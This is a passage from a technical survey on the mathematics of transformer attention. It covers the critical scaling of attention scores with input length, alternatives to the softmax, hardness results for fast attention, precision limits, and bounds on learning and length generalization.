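The two terms of the denominator are equal when λ = ln n / (1 − ρ), which is the lookup rule with a gap of 1 − ρ and no allowance for accuracy. For n = 1,000 and ρ = ½, this critical λ is 13.8. A token gives itself 13% of the weight at λ = 10, half at 13.8, and 96% at 20. In the limit of long inputs and without a residual connection, one layer moves all tokens to the same point if λ is below the critical scale and leaves them where they were if λ is above it. At the critical scale, the inner product between two tokens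 rises from ρ to 4ρ/(1 + 3ρ), here from 0.5 to 0.8.

If the scores are instead independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the critical λ is √(2 ln n), or about 3.7 for a thousand tokens and 5.3 for a million. Leaving out minor factors, about n·e^(−x²/2) tokens score near x, and each has a weight proportional to e^(λx). Their combined weight is proportional to n·e^(λx − x²/2), which is largest at x = λ. The highest of the n scores is about √(2 ln n). If λ is smaller than that, many tokens score near λ and share most of the weight, but if λ is larger, no token scores that high and the few highest-scoring tokens get most of the weight. Giorlandino and Goldt conjectured this law from an analogy with the random energy model, a physicists' model of disordered materials. Chen and colleagues, who rederive it for independent scores, point out that such a model makes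 the similarity of two tokens random, unrelated to where either token lies.

This smaller multiplier is consistent with the worst-case bound because the top score grows with n. At the critical point, λ times the top score is 2 ln n.

Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, draw the keys instead of the scores. The keys are random points on a sphere in d dimensions, and the query is a fixed direction q. A key at a small distance r from q scores lower than a perfect match by about λr²/2, so only keys within a distance of order 1/√λ get comparable weights. That region is a patch of the sphere's surface with d − 1 dimensions, and the expected number of keys in it is of order

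n · λ^(−(d−1)/2)

This number is of order 1 when λ is of order n^(2/(d−1)). Bruno and colleagues prove that every weight tends to zero if λ grows more slowly than this, and that the closest key receives all the weight if λ grows faster. At the critical scale, a few of the nearest keys share the weight in random proportions.

Blurring does little harm in this model. As long as λ grows at all, the output approaches Vq, the value that a perfect match would have. The values are a linear function of the keys, so keys near the query have similar values, and averaging them changes the output little. Blurring can do more harm in a head that looks up arbitrary facts, because two tokens with almost equal keys may hold unrelated values.

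The table shows by what factor the critical λ grows when the input grows from a thousand tokens to a million.

| Source | Assumption | Critical λ | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | every competitor trails by 1 − ρ | ln n / (1 − ρ) | 2 |
| Giorlandino and Goldt | normally distributed scores | √(2 ln n) | 1.4 |
| Bruno and colleagues | uniform keys, d = 3 | order n | 1,000 |
| Bruno and colleagues | uniform keys, d = 11 | order n^(1/5) | 4 |
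| Bruno and colleagues | uniform keys, d = 128 | order n^(2/127) | 1.1 |

The power law in the last row applies only to inputs so long that some keys come very close to the query. In 128 dimensions, a million tokens is far too few, because the best match among a million random directions has a cosine of only about 0.4. At that length the scores look normally distributed, and √log n is the better guide. However, Bruno and colleagues show that if the keys lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the surface's dimension replaces d, so a head with 128-dimensional keys may still follow one of the steeper laws.

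Dimension also explains the disagreement with the log n law. Chen and colleagues extend their result to tokens whose inner products vary between two constants below 1. In a fixed dimension, some inner products must approach 1 as the number of tokens grows, so this assumption can hold only if the dimension grows at least in proportion to log n. Bruno and colleagues keep the dimension fixed, and they get a power of n instead of log n because the tokens crowd together.

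These laws also apply to parameter norms. For token vectors of length 1, the λ in the sphere model is the length of the vector KᵀQx, which cannot exceed the spectral norm of QᵀK. A head with fixed weights therefore falls below the critical scale once its input is long enough, unless something else in the model raises its scores.

### Counting the near-winners

Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, calculate the critical scale from the scores alone, with no assumption about where they come from. Let N(t) be the number of tokens whose score before multiplication lies within t of the highest, counting the winner itself. The critical scale is

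Λ = the largest value of ln N(t) / t over all t > 0

By this definition, N(t) is never more than e^(Λt), and it equals e^(Λt) for at least one gap, t\*.

To see why Λ matters, divide every exponential by the winner's. The sum of the results is

Z = λ ∫ e^(−λt) N(t) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity

and the winner's weight is 1/Z. If λ is greater than Λ, replacing N(t) with its upper limit e^(Λt) gives Z ≤ λ/(λ − Λ), so the winner gets at least 1 − Λ/λ of the weight. If λ is smaller than Λ, consider the N(t\*) tokens within t\* of the top. Each adds at least e^(−λt\*) to the sum, so Z is at least N(t\*)^(1 − λ/Λ). At half the critical scale, the winner's weight is at most 1/√N(t\*).

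In the symmetrical model of Chen and colleagues, N jumps from 1 to n at a gap of 1 − ρ, so Λ = ln n / (1 − ρ). With 1,000 tokens, the top-scoring token's weight at half of Λ is about 3%. For normally distributed scores, Λ is typically of order √log n. For random keys on a sphere, the leading scores are about n^(−2/(d−1)) apart, and Λ grows as the inverse of that spacing.

N(t\*) may also be small, for example when the tokens form clusters of m near-duplicates, with a gap of δ inside a cluster and a larger gap of τ between clusters. Then Λ is the larger of ln m / δ and ln n / τ. With clusters of 10, δ = 0.05, τ = 1 and n = 1,000, these are 46 and 6.9. A λ of 15 gives the other clusters almost no weight, but it leaves the ten near-duplicates with similar weights. If two tokens tie exactly for the top score, Λ is infinite and no multiplier separates them.

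Hayase and Karakida tested the theory on Qwen-7B-Chat, a 2023 model trained on inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. They multiplied its scores by (log n / log 8192)^ξ on longer inputs and found that the exponent ξ that best predicted the text was 2.5 at 16,384 tokens and 2.0 at 32,768, for both books and scientific papers. The exponents estimated from the gaps between the model's scores were 2.3 and about 1.75. They also trained a small GPT model from scratch with a separate learnable multiplier for every context length up to 1,024. The learned multipliers grew as log n to a power of 0.35 to 0.46, compared with the 0.52 to 0.69 estimated from the score gaps.

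So the exponent on log n is above 1 for one model and below 1 for the other, as their score gaps indicate. The exact exponents are less certain because log n changes so little over these ranges. At 32,768 tokens, an exponent of 1 means multiplying the scores by 1.15, and an exponent of 2 means multiplying by 1.33. The fit for the small model also omits a constant term that earlier work included, and omitting a positive constant would by itself make the exponent look smaller than 1.

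Sharper attention also makes a head's output depend more on which tokens are in the context. *Token Sample Complexity of Attention* (Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues, 2026) treats the n tokens as a random sample and measures how fast the output approaches its value for infinitely many tokens. For a plain average, the error shrinks as 1/√n. It shrinks more slowly when the spectral norm of KᵀQ, weighted by the covariance of the tokens, is larger. The paper calls this norm the "attention horizon". For hard attention on normally distributed tokens, the error shrinks only as 1/√ln n, so going from a thousand tokens to a million reduces it by a factor of 1.4, compared with 32 for a plain average. In a model that classifies scientific papers, attending to a random quarter of the keys recovered most of the accuracy of full attention, but inputs with a large horizon needed more keys.

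### Scaling the scores with length

The simplest remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that depends on the input length n. Several constructions do this so that one set of weights works at every length. Nakanishi's Scalable-Softmax (SSMax) uses s·log n, with a separate s learned for each head. Once the input exceeds the training length, Qwen uses log n divided by the logarithm of the training length. YaRN, a method for extending a trained model to longer inputs, scales both queries and keys, so its multiplier grows as (log n)².

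With the multiplier s·log n, a match that leads every other token by δ gets a weight of

n^(sδ) / (n^(sδ) + n − 1)

As the input grows, the attention weight on the target position tends to 1 if sδ is greater than 1 and to 0 if it is smaller. Logarithmic scaling therefore preserves a lookup at every length, provided the score gap δ is above 1/s and doesn't shrink. It fails if the gap shrinks as more positions score close to the top.

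A multiplier that treats all positions alike has another drawback. Anson, Wang and Aitchison (2025), in *Scale-invariant attention*, found that with log n scaling, the share of attention that goes to the latest 100 tokens still falls quickly as the context grows. They wanted each tenfold range of distances, such as 10 to 100 tokens back and 100 to 1,000, to receive a similar total. For a token t steps back, their method computes

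new score = √(1 + 2 ln(1 + t/10)) × old score − 2 ln(1 + t/10)

If the old scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the expected exponential of the new score for a token t steps back is √e / (1 + t/10). At long distances this falls off roughly as 1/t, so each tenfold range of distances contributes about the same total. A token 1,000 steps back has its old score multiplied by 3.2 and then lowered by 9.2, so that score must be 2.9 standard deviations above average to match an average token close by. At 10,000 steps, it must be 3.6 standard deviations above average.

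Anson and colleagues trained a model with 162 million parameters this way. Without further training, it worked on inputs at least 16 times longer than those it had trained on, and its prediction error on long inputs was lower than that of the alternatives. It matched the best alternative at finding one planted fact in a long text.

### Replacing the softmax

The worst-case bound depends on the exponential, which gives every token some weight. Vasylenko and colleagues replace the softmax with α-entmax, which gives the weight

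[(α − 1)zⱼ − τ]₊^(1/(α−1))

to a token with score zⱼ. The bracket counts as zero when it is negative, and the threshold τ takes whatever value makes the weights sum to one. As α approaches 1, this becomes the softmax. With α = 2, the scores 2, 0 and 1 from the three-token example give weights of exactly 1, 0 and 0, where the softmax gave the first token 0.665.

A token whose score exceeds every other score by at least 1/(α − 1) gets all the weight, however long the input is. Setting τ so that this token's bracket equals 1 makes every other bracket zero or negative. An exact lookup therefore requires a gap of 1 for α = 2 or 2 for α = 1.5, and the required multiplier no longer depends on n or ε. For averaging, s matching tokens with equal scores share the weight equally, and the required gap is smaller.

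With α-entmax, attention can become too narrow as the input grows. The distance between the highest and lowest of n normally distributed scores grows as √log n, so with a fixed multiplier α-entmax excludes more and more tokens that may be relevant. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore add a multiplier of the form a + b(log n)^γ, which each head learns and adjusts to its input. A negative γ weakens the scores as the input grows, and γ = −½ exactly offsets the growing range of normally distributed scores. When they trained a 120-million-parameter language model with a free multiplier for each position, the learned curves differed clearly between heads, and a + b·log n fit many of them poorly.

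After training on sequences of 64 tokens, the model reached 95.3% accuracy on an associative recall task with 65,000 tokens, about a thousand times the training length, and did better than softmax and SSMax. This result was partly due to the position encoding, which combines attention without positions and attention with a distance penalty, and which helped every method compared. The gain in language modelling was smaller, with better retrieval at eight times the training length.

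### Small entries and fast algorithms

The size of the scores also affects how fast a computer can evaluate attention. The direct method computes all n² scores. Alman and Song (2023), in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, ask when an algorithm can approximate the output in nearly linear time. They let the key dimension d grow in proportion to log n and divide every inner product by d. If no entry of a query or key exceeds b, no score exceeds b².

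When b grows more slowly than √log n, their algorithm runs in time only slightly above proportional to n, and its error can be smaller than any chosen power of 1/n. It replaces the exponential with a polynomial of the score. Because the score is an inner product, the polynomial expands into a sum of r terms, each a factor computed from the query times a factor computed from the key. This replaces the n × n matrix of exponentials with the product of an n × r matrix and an r × n matrix. The algorithm multiplies the second of these by the values first, so it never writes out the n × n matrix. But the polynomial must approximate the exponential over the whole range from −b² to b², which requires a degree of at least order b². Once b² is of order log n, r can be as large as a power of n, and the algorithm loses its speed advantage.

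Alman and Song prove that when b is of order √log n, no algorithm can reach an error of 1/n^c, for some constant c, in time n^(2−q) for any q above zero. The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that no algorithm for a basic problem of logic is much faster than trying every assignment of true and false.

The worst-case bound for lookup explains why the threshold lies where it does. Since scores are at most b², giving one token 99% of the weight among a million requires b² ≥ 9.2, or b ≥ 3.03. In general, b must be at least of order √log n. No weight exceeds e^(2b²)/n, and if b grows more slowly than √log n, e^(2b²) grows more slowly than any power of n. The fast algorithm therefore covers heads that average large segments, whose multiplier need not grow with n, but not heads that can look up a single item in a long input.

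For three years, the lower bound excluded only extremely accurate approximations. In September 2026, *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues) extended it to every fixed error below ½, for values between 0 and 1. Under the same conjecture, no algorithm in time n^(2−q) can guarantee such an error once d is of order log n and b is of order √log n. The bound cannot extend to ½ itself, because an algorithm that always answers ½ is wrong by at most ½.

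The proof uses a lookup head with a default to find a close pair between two collections of n binary strings, a problem that is hard under the conjecture. The strings of one collection become queries and those of the other become keys, and the score falls with the number of digits in which two strings differ. Dummy keys score as high as a string at some chosen distance would. Real keys have a value of 1 and dummies a value of 0. The output is near 1 if a query has a real key closer than the chosen distance, because that key outweighs all the dummies, and near 0 if all real keys are clearly farther away. Even a crude approximation is enough to distinguish these cases, and repeating the test for order log n distances finds a close pair.

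Haverbeck and colleagues extend this to text generation, where a model processes the keys once and then answers many queries. After any polynomial-time preprocessing, each query still takes nearly n steps. This holds even if the task is only to return a small set of keys that holds a constant share of the attention, and a single key is guaranteed to hold that much.

These results concern guarantees for all inputs, and some cases are easier. An ordinary program can easily look up an exact label or position by using an index. Attention is also easier to compute in low dimension. *Support Basis* (Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues, 2025) cites an algorithm that takes about n^(2−1/d) steps when the dimension d is constant, even if the entries grow as a power of n. The parabola construction for position lookup has d = 2, so it takes about n^1.5 steps. On the easy side of the threshold, *WildCat*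 (2026) improves the guarantee to an error that shrinks faster than any power of 1/n, still in nearly linear time. It also allows the dimension to grow slightly faster than log n if the scaled entries stay bounded.

Real models rarely satisfy the condition on b. They divide scores by √d instead of d, so smaller entries are enough for a lookup. With d = 64 and a million tokens, the worst-case bound requires entries of only 1.07. Aliakbarpour and colleagues found entries above √log n in the queries and keys of four language models, including TinyLlama and Phi-2. Such entries are few, and the distribution has tails about as light as a normal distribution's. Their algorithm handles the few large entries exactly and the many small ones with the polynomial method. It provably takes less than quadratic time if the entries are independent. This is a strong assumption because the entries of a lookup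 head encode labels and positions. In Aliakbarpour and colleagues' tests on language tasks, their algorithm came close to exact attention, while Alman and Song's scored 0%.

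## Stacking constructed layers and computing with limited precision

An algorithm for a task such as arithmetic needs several attention layers, each working on the output of the one before. The differences in one layer's output must therefore be large enough for the next layer to act on. In long inputs they may be too small, because each token has little influence on an average over all the tokens.

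### How far one token can move the output

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019; usually cited as 2020, when the journal version appeared) proved that changing one input token other than the last changes a transformer's output at the last position by at most a constant divided by n. The lemma assumes that attention uses the ordinary softmax, the parameters do not depend on n, the position embeddings stay bounded, and the operations at each position are Lipschitz, meaning that their output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their input.

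Under these conditions all scores lie between some −C and C, so no attention weight exceeds e^(2C)/(n − 1). Suppose that token i changes. After one layer, the vector at position i may differ by a constant amount, but every other position feels the change only through a weight of order 1/n. In the second layer, another position again receives the change at i with a weight of order 1/n. It also receives changes of order 1/n from everywhere else, and their average is again of order 1/n. Each further layer only makes the constant larger. (The published proof tracks the changed values but not the changes they cause in the attention weights. Including those leaves the order 1/n as it is.)

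The constant e^(2C) can be large. With C = 5 it is about 22,000, so the limit excludes nothing until the input is longer than that.

A causal mask weakens the bound slightly, because early positions have few tokens to average over. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with L layers the change is at most of order (ln n)^(L−1)/n. A change in the first token shifts position j by order 1/j after one layer. At position n, the next layer averages these shifts to about (ln n)/n, because the sum of 1/j up to n is about ln n.

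They also show that the bound is tight, with a construction simple enough to compute by hand. Queries and keys are zero, the value matrix copies its input, and there is no feed-forward layer. The first token holds a 1 and all others hold 0. Since each layer adds its output to its input, the number mⱼ at position j becomes

new mⱼ = mⱼ + (m₁ + m₂ + … + mⱼ)/j

After one layer the last position holds 1/n, and after two it holds (2 + Hₙ)/n, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. If the first token's 1 were a 0, every number in the table would be zero, so the table shows how much that token affects the result.

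| Layers | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0000010 |
| 2 | 0.0095 | 0.000016 |
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.00015 |

Writing out intermediate steps does not avoid this problem. When two inputs differ in a few tokens and have different answers, their contexts differ only in those places until the two runs first generate different tokens, and the contexts keep getting longer. The output scores for the next token are therefore almost the same in both runs, so the model cannot score the right token higher by a fixed margin in each. Qiao and colleagues conclude that no single transformer of this kind can do arithmetic with a fixed margin on inputs of every length. This conclusion does not apply to the arithmetic transformer in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, because its weights change with n.

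### PARITY with a vanishing margin

The lemma rules out only a confident answer, so a softmax transformer might still answer correctly. Hahn notes that proving softmax transformers cannot evaluate logical formulas correctly at all would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed a two-layer softmax transformer that solves PARITY, correctly deciding at every length whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones.

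A special start token occupies position 0, the length n includes it, and there is no causal mask. The first layer takes plain averages, which give k/n, where k is the number of ones, and 1/n. The position embedding supplies i/n. The feed-forward layer then computes

( max(0, k − i − 1) − 2·max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1) ) / n

at each position i. The result is 1/n at position k and 0 everywhere else. In the second layer, the start token has two heads that look for this marker. One gives odd positions a score of c and even positions −c, and the other does the reverse. If k is odd, the marker gets more weight from the first head. The output is the first head's average minus the second's, which for even n is

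s = ± 2·tanh(c)/n²

with a plus sign if k is odd. For odd n the formula is messier, but the sign is still right.

With c = 1 and n = 10, s is 0.015 in size. With n = 1,000 it is 0.0000015, and the model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.5000004. s shrinks this quickly because the marker is only 1/n high, since fixed weights cannot enlarge it for every n, and the averages in the second layer divide it by about n again. In tests on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, the constructed model was always right, but the probability it assigned to the right answer approached 0.5. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives a later, three-layer construction whose output is the larger of two numbers. One of these is 1/(2n) − k/n, so for a string with a single 1 the output is at most 1/(2n) below zero.

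Such a margin is enough for a final answer but not for an intermediate result. Suppose a later head must attend to one position if k is odd and another if k is even. If its query is s and the two keys are 1 and −1, the scores differ by three millionths for n = 1,000. The head needs a multiplier of 1.5 million to put 99% of its weight on the right position. An error of 0.0001 from any other head that contributes to s would be far larger than s.

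### Four ways round the lemma

Yang and colleagues list four ways to keep a fixed margin, each of which breaks one of the lemma's conditions.

One is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with n. Chiang and Cholak illustrate this with the task of deciding whether a string begins with a 1. The start token gives position 1 a score of c and all other positions 0, and the output is

± ½ · e^c / (e^c + n − 1)

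For c = 1 and n = 1,000, this has magnitude 0.0014. Multiplying the scores by ln n turns e^c into n, which keeps the output's magnitude at least ¼. Their PARITY construction does not benefit in the same way, because tanh(c) cannot exceed 1, so even infinitely sharp attention leaves a margin of 2/n².

PARITY requires a different design, which Yang and colleagues build by stacking layers. The number of ones is even exactly when some position has as many ones before it as from it onwards. The model counts the ones on each side of every position, compares the two counts, counts the positions where they are equal, and tests whether that number is zero. A single position can decide the answer but contributes only 1/n to the average, so the count lookup uses a multiplier of n to restore it to full size. As a result, scores for a thousand tokens can reach about three million in magnitude, and a head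 with such large scores also magnifies errors in its inputs.

Large position embeddings can supply the same factor without changing the softmax. For counting, the embeddings must be of order n³ for n tokens, or about a billion for a thousand tokens. Numbers this large require high precision, and they also increase the input magnitude that error bounds depend on.

Layer normalisation can help because it is not always Lipschitz. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Chiang and Cholak add a final layer that reduces the vector to s, −s and zeros. Dividing by the standard deviation then turns s into ±√(d/2), where d is the width, however small s is. But real implementations add a small number, such as 0.00001, to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Normalisation then multiplies a tiny s by at most 316, so the margin for n = 1,000 rises only from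 0.0000015 to 0.0005, and the lemma applies again with a larger constant.

The last way is to round intermediate results, as *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* does for its k-hop construction. Rounding to 0 or 1 is cheap, because the feed-forward function that does it has only three straight pieces. Rounding to p bits is expensive, because there are 2^p possible results and no two neighbouring results can share a straight piece. If they did, an input between them would come out as a value between the two, which is not a p-bit number. A feed-forward network with ℓ layers of m ReLU units has at most (2m)^ℓ pieces, so Yang and colleagues conclude that

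(2m)^ℓ ≥ 2^p

Telling a million positions apart takes p = 20. A one-layer network then needs at least 524,288 units, and a two-layer network needs at least 512 per layer. Since p is of order log n, the width must grow as a power of n unless the depth grows too.

### Errors that pass from layer to layer

A network can round truth values, but an average over many tokens has too many possible values. A general simulation of average-hard attention therefore has to let small errors through and control how much they grow. Yang and colleagues prove the following, where δ is the smallest gap in any layer for inputs of length n and X is the largest entry in the input vectors, or 1 if that is larger:

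*For every average-hard transformer, and every target error that shrinks no faster than a power of 1/n, there is a multiplier λ of order (1/δ)·log(nX/δ) with which the softmax transformer with the same parameters stays within the target error at every position.*

There are finitely many inputs of each length, so the gap is always positive and the theorem covers every average-hard transformer. But the gap may shrink quickly as inputs get longer. S-RASP, a programming language for transformers, compiles to average-hard attention with a gap of order 1/n³. One S-RASP program checks whether brackets of several types nest correctly. For this program, the theorem gives a λ of order n³ log n, which is several billion for a thousand tokens, ignoring constant factors.

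If eₗ is the error after layer l, leakage and inherited error together give

eₗ ≤ a + r·eₗ₋₁, with a = KXn·e^(−λδ) and r = KX²λ

where K does not depend on n. After L layers the error is at most L·a·r^(L−1). Raising λ increases r, but e^(−λδ) falls much faster than λ^(L−1) rises, so a large enough λ always works.

The error can thus grow exponentially with depth, and Yang and colleagues describe the constant in their bound on λ as exponential in L. But their explicit formula contains only the logarithms of K and r, and K is at most exponential in L, so λ grows roughly as L².

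Suppose a two-layer construction processes 1,000 tokens and uses the same λ in both layers. In the first layer, each token looks up a flag, 0 or 1, at a single position, with a gap of 1. In the second, a head averages the values of the 100 tokens whose flag should be 1, using λ times the flag as the score. With λ = 12.2, a token that looks up a 1 among 999 zeros gets 0.995. Suppose 50 of the 100 flags are 0.995 and the other 50 are exactly 1. Their scores are 12.14 and 12.2, so each token with an exact flag gets about 6% more weight. If the 50 tokens with exact flags have a value of 1 and the 50 with inexact flags have a value of −1, the head returns 0.031 instead of the correct average, 0.

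| λ | Error in the flags | Error in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 12.2 | 0.0050 | 0.031 |
| 15 | 0.00031 | 0.0023 |
| 20 | 0.0000021 | 0.000021 |

The second layer multiplies the inherited error by about λ/2. Increasing λ still reduces the final error, because the error in the flags shrinks much faster than this multiplier grows.

Since a flag has only two correct values, a feed-forward layer can also round it to the nearer one before the second layer uses it. Rounding 0.995 to 1 brings the error of the average below 0.0001 with λ still at 12.2.

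### How many bits the proofs need

Many proofs assume a precision of order log n bits, which is enough because their weights are at most polynomial in n. Storing a number of size up to n^a to within 1/n^b takes about (a + b)·log₂ n bits. For n = 1,000 tokens, storing a number up to a million to within a millionth takes about 40 bits. With the same exponents, a million tokens would require about 80 bits per number. Weights that grow exponentially with n could need a number of bits proportional to n.

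Rounding errors also grow from layer to layer. If the weights and inputs are at most polynomial in n, each layer magnifies an error by at most a power of n, and a fixed number of layers together magnify it by at most a larger power. If each of five layers magnified errors by n³, the total would be n^15, and 16·log₂ n bits after the binary point would keep the final error near 1/n. For a thousand tokens, that is about 160 bits. The number of bits grows only as log n, but it is far more than standard hardware formats provide.

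The parabola for position lookup shows how soon these formats can fail. Its keys contain j², the square of the position. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number only up to 2²⁴, so some squares are inexact after position 4,096. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the limit is 256, so some squares are inexact after position 16.

Qiao and colleagues prove that a fixed model with fixed precision cannot be correct at every input length on tasks whose answer keeps changing as part of the input repeats, such as adding 1 + 1 + … + 1. Rounding to q decimal places makes the frequencies of rotary position encodings rational, so the encodings repeat after some period. Once more than 10^(2q) tokens have the same positive exponential, the softmax denominator exceeds the largest number allowed, and all the weights in that head become zero. Extending the repetition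 by a full period then leaves the output unchanged, even though the correct answer changes. They assume this overflow rule, but any fixed format rounds an attention weight of 1/n to zero once n is large enough.

### Softmax transformers with few bits

Very low precision can be enough if the model may grow with the input. The usual test is whether a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing out its steps as text. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) compares its construction with earlier ones. Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) used hard attention and a network of fixed size. Li and colleagues (2024) showed that softmax attention can work with a constant number of bits if the width grows with the logarithm of the running time, but their position embeddings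 depend on the problem, and storing them takes more parameters than the machine has steps. Jiang and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of a softmax transformer the same for every length, but their model writes exponentially many tokens.

The table gives the order of growth when the machine runs for up to t steps.

| Construction | Bits | Width | Depth | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | log t | constant | constant | constant |
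| Li and colleagues | constant | log t | constant | t (log t)² |
| Jiang and colleagues | t | constant | constant | constant |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | log log t | log t | log t | (log t)³ |

Brösamle and Eckstein begin with an average-hard transformer in which the vectors passed between layers contain only −1, 0 and 1, with positions written in binary. Inner products of queries and keys are whole numbers, so the gap does not shrink as a power of the length. A single head needs a factor of n to find the latest of many matches. They instead use binary search, which takes about log₂ n layers, or 20 for a million tokens. Each layer checks whether the later half of the remaining range contains a match, and keeps that half if it does.

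To switch to softmax, the construction multiplies the query and key matrices by a constant c, which multiplies the scores by c². If only the vectors are rounded and the attention weights are exact, the error bound can grow by a factor of 480,012 per layer when the vectors and the feed-forward layers both have width 100, or by about 10¹¹⁴ over 20 layers. Yet for a million tokens and a key dimension of 20, a c of about 50 is enough, because the leakage falls exponentially with c².

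Rounding the attention weights causes an error that no choice of c removes. Three tied tokens should each get a weight of ⅓, which no binary format can store exactly. The construction therefore follows every attention layer with a feed-forward network that moves any entry within ¼ of −1, 0 or 1 back to that value. This doubles the number of layers, but c then needs to grow only as (log t)^¾. A few bits are enough for the leading digits of each number at any length, but the exponent needs order log log t bits because attention weights can be as small as 1/n. By the paper's calculation, bfloat16 is enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. This doesn't contradict the lemma, because the depth, the width and c all grow with t, though slowly.

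Brösamle and Eckstein also tested whether size or precision matters more in training. They trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by writing out a search. Six-layer models trained on searches of up to 16,384 tokens failed well before that length. Eight-layer models did well, but switching the six-layer models from bfloat16 to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. Longer training helped the six-layer model somewhat, so it may have failed partly because of how well it learned, and not only because of what six layers can express.

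## Theorems about what training finds

A constructive proof doesn't establish how many examples a learner would need to identify the right weights, or whether training would reach them. The size of the constructed weights affects the number of examples, because networks restricted to small weights can compute fewer distinct functions, so a learner has fewer wrong ones to rule out.

### From a norm to a number of examples

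Suppose the label of a string of n bits is 1 exactly when three particular bits are all 1, and a learner must find those three bits. For n = 400 there are 10.6 million possible triples. A triple that gives the wrong label on more than 1% of strings has a probability of at most 0.99^m of fitting m random examples, so about 2,100 examples are enough to rule out all such triples with 99% confidence. For n = 1,000,000 there are 1.7 × 10¹⁷ possible triples, but about 4,400 examples are enough, because the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of triples.

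Attention weights are real numbers, so a class of heads has infinitely many members. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, count them up to a tolerance. They bound the covering number, which is the size of the shortest list of heads such that every head in the class nearly agrees with some head on the list. If the input vectors have length at most 1 and the norm of QᵀK is at least 1, their bound for a single head gives a sufficient number of examples of order

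m = (d · ‖QᵀK‖ · ‖V‖ / E)² · log(mn)

apart from minor logarithmic factors. Here d is the width, and E is the largest acceptable difference between the error on the training examples and the error on new ones. The norm of QᵀK is the length of its longest column, and the norm of V is the spectral norm.

The input length n appears only inside the logarithm for two reasons. First, if no score changes by more than t, the attention weights change by at most 2t in total, however many tokens there are. Second, each score is a linear function of a token, and the log covering number of such functions grows only logarithmically with the number of tokens, which is mn here. Trainable position embeddings could make the dependence on n linear, because each extra position would add parameters.

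Edelman and colleagues also construct heads and apply the bound to them. To select q fixed positions, a head needs a query matrix whose Frobenius norm is of order log(nq), and key and value matrices whose norms are of order q. For fixed q and d, the number of examples in the bound grows as the cube of log n, so going from a thousand tokens to a million multiplies it by about 8. If d also grows as log n, to make room for nearly perpendicular position vectors, the factor is about 32. A single head that picks the latest of many matches needs a multiplier of order n, so the same increase in length multiplies the bound by at least a million. The bound gives only a sufficient number of examples, so this does not prove that picking the latest match is hard to learn.

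The bound holds for every head in the class at once, so any low-norm head that fits the examples will do well on new inputs from the same source, however the learner found it. The construction guarantees that such a head exists. But to conclude that learning succeeds, we have to assume an ideal learner that always minimizes the training error within the norm limit, which gradient descent may not do.

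This assumption can matter a great deal, for example if the label is instead the parity of the three hidden bits. Two different parities disagree on half of all strings, so 30 examples are enough to identify the right one among the 10.6 million with 99% confidence. Yet Edelman and colleagues cite a proof that batch gradient descent needs a number of steps of order n^q to learn a parity of q hidden bits, which is 64 million for n = 400 and q = 3. In their own experiments in 2021, transformers did learn parities of three bits out of 10, 15 or 20, and their accuracy jumped suddenly from chance to perfect.

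### Inputs longer than any in training

These sample bounds don't cover inputs longer than the training examples. In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) ask how long the training inputs must be for a model that fits them to be correct at every length. They study "limit transformers", which are idealised models with unlimited context and attention scores multiplied by ln n. The position embeddings repeat every P positions, and any other effect of position depends only on the distance between tokens and is zero beyond τ tokens.

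For one layer, suppose that the target and the trained model are both of this type and agree to within ε on every input of up to N tokens. Izzo and colleagues prove that they then agree to within order ε on all inputs, if N is of order

max( 2^(p/δ), W²P⁷k⁶τ²/ε² )

where k is the number of distinct tokens, and W combines the norms of the embeddings and of all weight matrices except Q and K. The network rounds anything below 2^(−p) to zero. The gap δ is the smallest nonzero difference between two scores that the same query can give.

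The term 2^(p/δ) is the length at which attention becomes hard. If a token's score is δ below the top score, its exponential is n^(−δ) times the top token's, which rounds to zero once n reaches 2^(p/δ). With p = 8, this length is 256 tokens for a gap of 1, 65,536 for a gap of ½, and 10²⁴ for a gap of 0.1. From that length on, the output depends only on the proportions of the different tokens tied for the top score. The proof replaces a long input with a short one that has nearly the same proportions in both models. Since the models' outputs match on the short input, they must nearly match on the long one.

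Q and K affect this bound only through the gap δ. Doubling every score doubles δ and reduces the required training length from 65,536 to 256. Larger attention weights therefore shorten the required length, whereas they increase the number of examples in the bound of Edelman and colleagues. For two layers with unlimited precision, the required length in Izzo and colleagues' bound instead grows exponentially with a polynomial in the spectral norms, including that of QᵀK. The second layer receives blends instead of discrete tokens, and a sharp softmax can turn a tiny difference between two blends into a large one.

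A construction alone does not determine N, because δ is the smaller of the target's gap and the trained model's gap, and W includes the norms of both. A model that fits all short inputs with a tiny gap may still fail on longer ones. Izzo and colleagues leave open whether the gap matters in practice or only in the proof. They tested the role of W by training one-layer models to compute sin(ωx), where x is the difference between the counts of two tokens, divided by the sum of those counts. On long inputs, the error levelled off at a value that rose with ω and fell with the length of the training inputs.

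### Why a few long strings can be worth more than many short ones

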